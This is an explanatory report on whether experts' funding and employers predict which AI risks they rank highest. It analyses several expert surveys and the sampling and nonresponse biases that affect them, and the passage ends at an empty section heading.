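# Do funding and institutional affiliation predict which AI risks experts rank highest?

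## The question and four ways affiliation and opinion can be linked

Experts disagree about which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) matter most. Some put existential risk first, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because they expect companies to build systems that nobody can control. Others put present-day harms first, such as discrimination by hiring software, fraud, loss of privacy, and misinformation. Still others fear how rival states will use AI against each other. Governments and philanthropists take advice from all these groups on what to regulate and fund, so it matters why the experts disagree.

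One popular answer is money. Somebody pays every expert, and each side likes to explain the other's opinions by pointing at who does.

Critics of people who worry about extinction from AI say that the worry follows philanthropic money. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argues that organisations tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and some of its donors fund work on existential risk. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports on a memo circulating in the White House in which an outside political adviser to Trump wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". Zachary Robinson,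 who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may well be true, but a small share of the movement's budget can still be a large share of a small research field's funding.

The charge is also made in the other direction. According to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, said that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down because he wants to sell more chips. Researchers also have an interest in playing down the risks. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records the argument that public talk of AI risk could cost the field its research funding, invite regulation and bring on another "AI winter",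 a period in which funders lose interest. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some people who fear extinction have dismissed the concerns of researchers on present-day harms as a fight about status.

Corporate interest can explain both calm and alarm about AI, so on its own it doesn't predict which one to expect. Bristow and colleagues also list ways that talk of extinction can serve an AI company: it makes the product look powerful, attracts recruits and investors, can lead to rules that weigh on smaller competitors, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. So critics attribute Huang's calm to Nvidia's profits, and the alarm of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to Anthropic's profits. Anyone making this accusation seriously has to name the interest and say which opinion should follow from it before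 looking at what the expert thinks.

Most of the experts in this debate belong to one of five groups. Academics do research at universities, often with outside funding. Staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, build and test the technology that some of them warn about. Nonprofit safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control, largely on philanthropic grants. Researchers on present-day harms study what AI does to people now, and WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes how some of them regard talk of a future superintelligence as a distraction from these harms. Government and national-security analysts work for states, or for institutes that advise them, on how AI changes the balance between rivals. These groups are rough, and Bristow and colleagues add regulators, venture capitalists and open-source developers,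 among others, and point out that political loyalties cut across all of them.

### Three measures that commentators confuse

We need to specify which of an expert's views we mean before asking whether affiliation predicts it. Risk priority is the AI risk an expert ranks or rates highest. Probability of catastrophe is the chance the expert gives to one particular outcome. General worry is how concerned the expert is about AI as a whole.

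*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of risk priority. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants answer in several rounds, see the group's answers, and may revise their own. Hinton and Huang gave probabilities instead. Hinton told NDTV that the risk of catastrophic harm is 10–20%, which he called more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. Huang put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. They disagree, but they were also answering different questions, since only Huang's had a deadline.

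People can worry about a risk and still give it low priority. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that AI ranks 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, as reported in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Voters are not experts, and Shor's list covers all of politics, but an expert could also hold both attitudes.

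Experts who agree on the probability of a risk can still rank it differently because they hold different values. Suppose two experts both put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. One ranks extinction first because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. The other ranks discrimination first because he thinks the first duty is to people who already bear more than their share of harm. Bristow and colleagues describe a similar split, in which people worried about extinction tend towards utilitarian values and people worried about present-day harms towards egalitarian ones. They find that this difference exists independently of the probabilities either side assigns.

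Survey researchers sometimes ask both how likely a risk is and what deserves more priority. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an opinion piece, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Neither result shows that any respondent ranked extinction as the top risk. To guide funders, the organisers of *Expert Survey* (2025) asked which technical research would most reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). An expert can rank one risk highest and still think that money would do more good elsewhere, because nobody knows how to make progress on that risk.

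### Affiliation and conflict of interest

Affiliation covers four kinds of tie: an expert's employer, funder, investments and advocacy memberships. These ties often suggest different interests, so it helps to name them separately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, lists its funder separately from its authors' employers. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), a leading philanthropic funder of AI safety work, funded the project but had no role in the research, according to the paper. Two authors, James Dao and Soroush Pour, worked for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. A single "affiliation" column would leave out either the funder or the employer. The Delphi study's author list also leaves out information, since several people appear as "Independent", which means they claim no employer but doesn't show who funds them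 or what shares they own.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest in that company's trial even if she rules fairly, so having one is not in itself misconduct. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) note in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* that a universal definition is hard to find, but that most definitions involve a personal interest interfering with a professional duty.

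The same job can give an expert both knowledge of a subject and a stake in what is recommended about it. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends, among other things, protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI systems. The paper discloses that such recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. The recommendations could still be good, since people who audit AI systems for a living know a good deal about auditing.

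Sincerity does not remove a conflict of interest. Hagendorff and Meding cite medical studies in which financial incentives biased physicians who reported being unaffected. Physicians also tend to assume, wrongly, that small gifts do not change their behaviour. Much of this influence is unconscious, and Hagendorff and Meding stress that it need not involve any lack of integrity. In more than 10,000 machine-learning papers from three large conferences between 2015 and 2019, they found only three explicit conflict-of-interest statements.

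### One researcher, four explanations

Petra, a hypothetical machine-learning researcher, ranks extinction first among AI risks, and her salary comes from a foundation that funds work on preventing extinction. Suppose that across the field, people with such funding rank extinction first more often than people without it. This pattern could arise in four ways.

Petra may have held her view first. Perhaps she became convinced while reading about the subject as a student, then applied to the foundation because it cared about the same thing. Or perhaps she applied to a dozen funders, and this one picked her over equally able candidates because it liked her answer. Both are selection, in which the view leads to the tie through the researcher's choice or the funder's. Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe selection by the researcher's choice in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy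 to Trump's AI villain*, writing that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already believed that AI could do great good and great harm.

Astral Codex Ten makes the same case for company leaders. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Sam Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence ten months before he started OpenAI. The dates are strong evidence that these companies' commercial interests did not cause the fear. They are much weaker evidence about the present, since a company's interests can still influence how loudly a leader voices a sincere belief and which laws he asks for. Selection can cause problems too. If a foundation hires only people who agree with it, more papers about extinction will appear, and the public will hear from more worried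 experts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Under influence, the affiliation comes first and changes either private belief or public speech. Petra might have taken the grant with no firm opinion, spent three years among colleagues who talked about extinction over lunch, and come to rank it first. Or she might privately rank fraud first but keep this out of any document that the foundation might read. An anonymous survey could reveal an opinion she withholds, but it would not undo a change of belief. Influence can also be respectable, as when a company shows a new employee what its unreleased models can do and this evidence makes her more worried.

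Employers may not push experts towards the opinion that critics expect. thezvi says AI companies discourage current staff from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that companies using extinction as marketing would be unlikely to do this. He sides with those who are worried about the risk, and a company might restrict its staff so that executives can control the discussion, rather than to suppress it. But if he is right, these companies make their staff sound calmer than they are. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on algorithmic harms have also suffered professional penalties for raising them, often at companies that now invest in work on extinction, or at least claim to support it.

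A common cause is a third factor that produces both the tie and the view. Suppose Petra's engineering training made numerical arguments about remote catastrophes feel natural to her and also gave her the skills the foundation was paying for. Then neither the grant nor the opinion produced the other. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that the philosopher Theodore Lechterman suggested something similar to AFP. He said effective altruism appeals more easily to people who make decisions from data, so engineers and software developers may like it more than humanities graduates do. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits with the observation by Bristow and colleagues that the two best-known camps grew out of different disciplines, one from critical theory and the study of algorithmic fairness among other fields, the other partly from control theory. Knowledge and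 exposure can also be common causes, for instance when early contact with a powerful system both makes someone worried and starts their career.

A sampling artefact is a link that exists only among the people who answered a survey. Suppose a field contains 100 grantees and 100 university staff, and 30 in each group rank extinction first, so affiliation and opinion are not linked. The survey organisers reach all the university staff through a directory, but they reach the grantees through a mailing list about extinction, to which 24 of the 30 worried grantees subscribe and only 14 of the other 70. If everyone they reach replies, they will find that 63% of grantees (24 of 38) rank extinction first, against 30% of university staff. Even if everyone answers honestly, the gap comes entirely from how the grantees were reached. Interviews could have a similar problem. Palisade Research published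 conversations with AI company employees about existential risk in which, according to thezvi, the speakers tended to be people who had left. People who resign over a danger are unlikely to resemble those who stay.

All four can operate at once. A mild worry may have helped Petra get her grant, and the grant may then have deepened the worry. Separating the contributions of the four requires evidence beyond a single survey, such as records of what the same people thought before and after they received funding.

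### Predicting, causing and refuting

Affiliation predicts risk priority if knowing an expert's affiliation improves a guess about which risk they rank highest. This is a weaker claim than saying that affiliation causes the ranking. Knowing that a man teaches at a seminary helps one guess that he believes in God, but very few people think the job made him a believer. The possible explanations for the link have different consequences when funding changes. If Petra, who ranks extinction first, lost her grant, she would keep that ranking under selection or a common cause. If the grant had influenced only what she said, she may start saying something else the following week, but if it had changed her belief, that belief could outlast the money by decades. If the link was a sampling artefact, it would disappear in a better sample.

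A prediction about a group can also fail for the people of most interest. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hinton and Bengio, whom it counts as independent of the big AI companies, are alarmed, while LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and is not. Three people are a very small sample, though, and an opponent could cite Amodei as a counterexample.

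Suppose somebody proved that Petra would never have worried about extinction without the foundation's money. That would explain her belief, but it would not change how likely extinction is. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the writer calls the popular versions of effective altruism and two related movements absurd and admits that their prominence among people who fear AI gives him pause, but he concedes that this doesn't show that "AI is fine". *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x risks from agi* makes a similar concession from the opposite side. It lists self-interest as one reason people dismiss the danger, but grants that there are also rational arguments for doing so. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio looks at his own psychology as well, using his inner struggle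 to ask why "generally rational colleagues" disagree so strongly.

Funding affects how much a listener who cannot judge the arguments should rely on an expert's word. Suppose the listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI systems will escape human control. Petra would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so hearing it from her should raise the listener's estimate to about 43%. If the foundation's influence were so strong that she would make the claim with probability 0.9 either way, her word would carry no information and the estimate should stay at 20%. A listener who drops to 5% on learning about the grant has treated a reason for ignoring Petra's word as evidence that she is wrong. If she has published her arguments, the listener or someone more expert can check them directly, whoever paid for the work.

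Selection makes testimony less informative in another way. If a foundation chooses ten grantees because they agree with it, each may be sincere and have excellent reasons, but we can't tell from their number how common the view is among experts.

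## Surveys that compare experts by employer

A few surveys have asked many experts the same questions, which is necessary to measure how common a view is and whether it varies by employer. Most respondents work at universities or in industry generally, so the results are more informative about those two groups than about safety institutes or frontier AI companies.

### What academics and firm staff worry about most

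O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London (UCL), gathered 43,325 preprints (papers shared before peer review) posted to a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They used preprints because researchers in firms and the public sector post them, as well as academics. They emailed a random 99,516 of the 165,226 authors they found on these papers. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, of whom 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector.

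The paper's 7.6% response rate counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the analysis includes 4,260 (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, since people who like answering questions about AI are unlikely to be typical of the field.

The closest measure of risk priority was an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. One researcher drafted 65 categories after reading a tenth of the answers, and the team reduced them to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The team then tested five traits to see whether some groups named a worry more often than others. They included employer because they expected different institutions and incentives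 to produce different worries.

Respondents' concerns mostly did not differ by employer. Exaggerated claims about AI worried 7% of firm staff and 4% of the others, and jobs worried 9% and 7%. About 2% of university and research staff mentioned environmental damage, against 0% of firm staff after rounding. Existential risk is not on the list of differences because, as the survey's main coder, Karanam, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the share who put it first, about 3%, was consistent between academia and industry.

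Some of these gaps could be due to chance. With 51 categories and the usual 5% threshold for significance, two or three categories would pass the threshold even if the two groups were identical. The gaps on hype and the environment look too strong to be chance. The paper reports a p-value of .00002 for each, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ. It prints the same figure for a third, unrelated comparison, so at least one of them may be a copying error. It prints no p-value for jobs. The environmental gap also rests on few people, since 1.3% of 3,718 answers is about 48.

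The lack of a gap on existential risk is equally doubtful, because only about 126 people named it. Even if everyone outside the universities worked in a firm, making about 855 firm staff among those who answered, the gap would have to reach roughly 1.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. If 4% of firm staff and 3% of academics put existential risk first, this survey would probably not detect the difference, though it would have detected a threefold gap.

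The gaps between firm staff and academics only partly match companies' financial interests. A company that sells AI gains when people worry less about it, so a critic of the industry should expect its staff to play down the risks. Consistent with this, firm staff raised no environmental worries and were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But they also mentioned hype and mass unemployment more often than academics did, and an AI company has no obvious reason to want its staff worrying about either. Engineers in firms may mention hype more simply because they hear more sales talk. The environmental gap may come from the sample, which also includes researchers from other sciences who use AI, and a climate scientist who worries about electricity consumption probably works at a university.

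Copyright is a cleaner test of whether experts' views follow their employers' interests, because AI companies train their models on other people's text and images and would rather not pay for them. In the UCL survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work, a difference that was not statistically significant.

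Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported from the same project that people working in the AI industry were "perhaps unsurprisingly" more likely than the British public to favour letting companies train on anything publicly available (25% to 20%). However, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, about 27% of the public and 26% of industry researchers favoured unrestricted training. The figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that being paid by industry makes researchers more permissive.

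Similar shares of firm staff and academics also said that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

### Why 3% is a soft number

O'Donovan and colleagues cite the 3% who worry most about existential risk to argue that the field of AI safety wrongly puts speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate ones. That number depends on how the coders categorized answers. They put answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk (3.4%) and made a separate category for alignment and control (4.0%), the problem of keeping AI systems true to human values and under human command. People who fear extinction from AI usually fear it because of that problem.

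Combined, the two categories would hold at most 7.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into both, and would rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. A few more answers fall into the related categories of advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). But anyone who merges these categories should also merge the competing ones, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about losing control of AI are a minority under any fair grouping, though a larger one than the headline figure.

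Karanam notes that the 3% figure is incomplete and that a larger group worried about control or alignment. She does not say whether that larger group was also spread evenly between universities and firms. The evidence that employer makes no difference therefore covers the people who wrote about extinction, but may not cover those who wrote about control or alignment, the most commonly feared cause of extinction.

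### Employer compared with gender and beliefs about AI

The UCL team ran the same kind of test on other traits, which gives some idea of whether the employer gaps are large or small. One was whether the respondent thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means a system that can do most tasks at least as well as people.

| Worry | Groups compared | Share of each group naming it |
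|---|---|---|
| Hype | Firm staff / university and research staff | 7% / 4% |
| Jobs | Firm staff / university and research staff | 9% / 7% |
| Environment | Firm staff / university and research staff | 0% / 2% |
| Bias | Women / men | 8% / 4% |
| Hype | AGI inevitable / not inevitable | 2% / 10% |
| Existential risk or alignment | AGI inevitable / not inevitable | 5% / 1% |
| Privacy | AGI inevitable / not inevitable | 5% / 2% |

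Beliefs about AGI go with much larger differences than employers do. People who doubted that AGI is inevitable were five times as likely to name hype, and people who thought it inevitable were five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment. (The sums suggest that the 5% and 1% describe existential risk alone. About half the sample thought AGI inevitable and a quarter did not. If the figures covered both worries, some 18% of the remaining quarter would have had to name one of them to reach a total of 7.4%, unless most of the answers fell into both categories.)

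The survey found that experts' views on whether AGI is coming predict their views on whether it might kill everyone, but the two questions are closely related. Someone who doubts that machines will ever match people has little reason to fear that they will take over. The survey also can't show why experts expect AGI, and an employer or funder could have influenced that view. A researcher who joins a company that regularly announces that AGI is near might come to think it inevitable.

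Gender is a fairer comparison, since nobody's job determines it and it is not an opinion about AI. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, a gap of four percentage points. The largest gap between employers was three points, between firms and universities on hype. Neither gap is a good reason to discredit what a group says, because people in different positions notice different harms.

### Safety researchers as a group of their own

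The UCL figures do not separate out researchers at nonprofit safety organisations, who presumably fall under universities and research organisations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) counts safety researchers separately ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts.

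Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers rated it 1.57 on average, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. This is by far the largest gap between occupations in any of these surveys, but it does not by itself prove that safety researchers' views follow their pay.

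The groups were small, however, with about 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry. These sizes are inferred from the averages, because when people answer in whole numbers, the average is a whole total divided by the number of people. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), the industry averages all fit a group of 14 (3.57 is 50/14), and the academic averages all fit a group of 55 (3.27 is 180/55). Field's percentages for the three careers (9.3%, 66.3% and 16.3%) also fit a total of 86 people, not 111, and only 87 respondents got as far as the last third of the survey.

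Field gives a standard deviation of 1.19 for this statement, which measures how widely the answers were spread. With that spread, the averages of groups of 14 and 55 will often differ by 0.36 by chance, so the gap of 0.30 between industry and academia is not evidence of a real difference. The gap of 1.70 between academics and safety researchers is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce for groups of 7 and 55. Even if Field had found an eighth safety researcher who strongly agreed that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average would have risen only to 2.00.

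These seven safety researchers did differ from the academics, but most of them came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. The whole gap could come from who applied or who was accepted, without the fellowship changing anyone's mind. A survey of safety researchers from ten organisations would better represent the profession, but the job itself presupposes a view about which risks matter.

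Some of Field's other results do not support critics of industry. An AI company's management might like its staff to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, but industry respondents agreed with this statement least, averaging 1.86, against 2.14 among safety researchers and 2.29 among academics. With 14 people, the order could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that industry respondents were more impatient with safety work. All three groups tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (4.71 among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry).

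Field favors differences in knowledge as the explanation for the disagreement. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

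Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, although people can't learn much from five minutes of reading.

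### Extinction, loss of control and the missing company staff

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, mostly asking for forecasts and probabilities rather than priorities. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compared the academics and industry staff among the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey. A larger share of the academics gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but a larger share of the industry staff gave at least a 5% chance to this happening because people could not control advanced AI.

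These two results seem to conflict. Failing to control AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so a person who gives the first a 5% chance should give the second at least as much. Both results could still be true if academics were thinking of other routes to extinction, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. But a change of wording or chance could also explain them. The analysis included any question with 30 or more answers, and its writer warns that nobody has examined the work rigorously, so it doesn't reliably show whether academics or industry staff are more frightened.

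The same analysis found differences by factors other than current employer. Researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than more experienced researchers did. Those who had been undergraduates in North America were more pessimistic than those who had studied in Europe or Asia, and those who had thought a lot about human-level machines were more worried than those who hadn't. These differences could distort a simple comparison of employers, because early-career researchers and North American graduates may not be equally common in universities and firms.

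AI Impacts ran its latest survey, the one Astral Codex Ten cited, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that most groups replied to the previous survey, in 2023, at similar rates.

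Equal reply rates don't correct for an invitation list that leaves people out. The organisers said that staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to build the list. Portfolio reports results only for the whole sample, without separate figures for universities and firms. Other expert studies also include few frontier company staff. In the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 102 of the participants worked at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. When a survey finds that industry and academic experts hold similar views, its industry respondents mostly work at companies that are not accused of bias.

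The 2024 survey does help with a related suspicion, that each survey team finds the risk its backers favour. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they dislike that it asks researchers for the probability of extinction. In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The UCL team has backers too. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) lists grants from UK Research and Innovation, the UK's public research funder, including one from its Responsible AI programme. O'Donovan and colleagues end their paper by urging policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

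But AI Impacts also asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve, and the answers were similar to UCL's. Of the respondents, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. An organisation devoted to existential risk thus published a ranking with misinformation well above runaway AI. The two teams' headline figures differ mainly because AI Impacts asked how likely extinction is and UCL asked what worries people most.

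Other surveys of experts provide less evidence about employers. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, they grouped the scientists by how they perceive risks and benefits, and tested whether these groups were associated with political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone in that group could emphasise either the risks or the benefits in public without lying, so an expert who sounds calmer or more alarmed after changing jobs may not have changed their views.

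The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey measured optimism about AI. Portfolio reports that 56% of the 1,013 American experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. That gap is much wider than any between universities and firms in the UCL data. Whatever makes AI researchers hopeful about AI seems to influence them before they choose between academia and industry. It could be their knowledge of AI, or the fact that researchers in both places earn a living from it. If earning a living from AI is the cause, comparing university researchers with company researchers won't reveal it.

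Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the most recent and smallest poll, which the publication Cybernews ran online with 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Most respondents thought the major risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society, as in the larger surveys. If the poll had the same mix of employers as UCL's, only about 24 respondents would have worked outside universities and research organisations, too few for a useful comparison with the rest.

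### Nobody asked who pays

The accusations that began this debate are about funders at least as much as employers. O'Donovan and colleagues report their respondents' employer sector, degree, gender, country and involvement with AI. Field reports what kind of work respondents do and how long they have worked in machine learning. Neither reports who funds the respondents. None of the results above separates people with philanthropic grants from people with corporate or government ones, so employer has to serve as a proxy for funding source.

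An expert's type of employer is a poor proxy for their funding. Petra, the hypothetical researcher whom a foundation pays to study extinction, could work at a university. The UCL survey would then have put her in the 77% at universities, alongside colleagues with grants from a chip maker or a defence ministry and colleagues who have never had a grant. The "firm" group would similarly have mixed a frontier company's staff with people who build fraud filters for a bank.

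Comparing experts by employer could hide large differences between experts with different funders, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 academics, 50 of whom live on grants from foundations that worry about extinction. Twenty of those 50 name extinction as their greatest worry, as do 14 of the other 950, for a total of 34, or 3.4%. If 34 of 1,000 firm staff also named it, the survey would find no difference between academia and industry, even though 40% of the foundations' grantees put extinction first, compared with 1.5% of other academics. The real surveys are equally compatible with this scenario and with one in which grants make no difference.

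## Who is recruited and who answers

A survey can also make a view look common among experts when it isn't, because organisers choose whom to invite and invitees choose whether to reply. Either choice can depend on what people think about AI.

No official register of AI experts exists, so survey organisers have to find or build a list of people to invite, called a sampling frame. Suppose 1,000 people study the risks of AI. Two hundred of them belong to organisations that work on extinction, and 160 of those rank it first. The other 800 publish at fairness conferences, and 40 of those rank extinction first. Across the whole field, 20% rank it first, but a team that surveys only the organisations will report 80%, and a team that surveys only the conference authors will report 5%. Both teams can truthfully say they surveyed experts on AI risk. The bias can be unintentional, since most people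 start with the colleagues they know.

### When worried people reply more often

Even with a perfect list, nonresponse bias can distort the result. This is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Let p be an expert's chance of replying, and let y be 1 if the expert is concerned about extinction and 0 if not. The share of concerned people among the replies will then exceed their true share by approximately

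bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

Cov(p, y), the covariance, measures how much the chance of replying and the opinion vary together. If they are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 experts (30%) are concerned, and that 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of everyone else. The organisers receive 60 replies from concerned experts and 70 from the others, and report that 46% of experts are concerned (60 of 130). The formula gives the same 16-point gap between 30% and 46%. The covariance between the chance of replying (p) and being concerned (y) is the average of p times y (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06) minus the product of their averages (0.13 × 0.3 = 0.039), or 0.021. Dividing this by the average chance of replying, 0.13, gives 0.16.

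If 30% of the experts invited to a survey are concerned, and they are only 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others (15% against 10%), concerned experts will make up 39% of respondents. The bias can also go the other way. If concerned experts are tired of questions about catastrophe and reply half as often as everyone else, they will make up about 18%.

A higher response rate makes a survey more accurate only if it makes the two groups' rates more equal. If all 300 concerned experts and half of the others replied, the response rate would be 65% instead of 13%, but the survey would still show 46% of respondents as concerned. University College London's survey, which analysed answers from about 4% of the people it invited, could be accurate if the other 96% ignored it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. But organisers can rarely find out the opinions of people who did not answer.

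### Who answered AI Impacts in 2023

For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses (15%). They told invitees only that the topic was the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their views on risk. They also offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which offering money led to a much higher response rate.

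The organisers then took random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and looked up public information about both groups. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, which implies a response rate of about 9%. Academics must therefore have been more than 1.6 times as likely to reply as industry staff. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, women were 66% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

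By the formula, these gaps matter only if the groups differ in their opinions. Industry staff and academics gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (5%), so the shortage of industry staff probably had little effect on that number. Respondents who were undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. The shortage of replies from Asia may therefore have made the field look slightly less worried than it is.

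This check has a blind spot, because nobody lists their probability of extinction on a personal web page. The industry staff who replied could have been unusually worried or unusually calm for their companies. Interest in the subject could also have led worried people to reply more often. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. (One table in the paper shows a far larger gap, with 71% of the people who had thought more, against 34% of the others, giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome. It can't be right if the next table is, where the median for both groups is 5%.)

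Sandkühler and colleagues reply that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so committed activists can't have dominated the survey. This is a good argument against a large distortion. When asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Even if everyone in that 10.3% gave this answer, removing them all would lower the share only to about 31%.

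A smaller distortion is still possible. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If researchers who held this view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the true range would be 29% to 41%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 23% to 35%. The ratio of 1.5 is close to the gaps that the organisers found between demographic groups, although opinion may affect replies less than having a busy job does. Even after a correction of this size, a large share of the field would still be worried.

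The list of invitees is a separate problem. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Many researchers who put discrimination first publish there. Sandkühler and colleagues had already expanded their list from two venues to six, and found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. But all six publish mainly technical work, so we can infer little from this about the authors Mitchell had in mind.

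Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She guessed that junior people would be more likely to reply, and the citation figures suggest she was right. This skew may not have mattered much, since respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task.

### The sponsor and the wording

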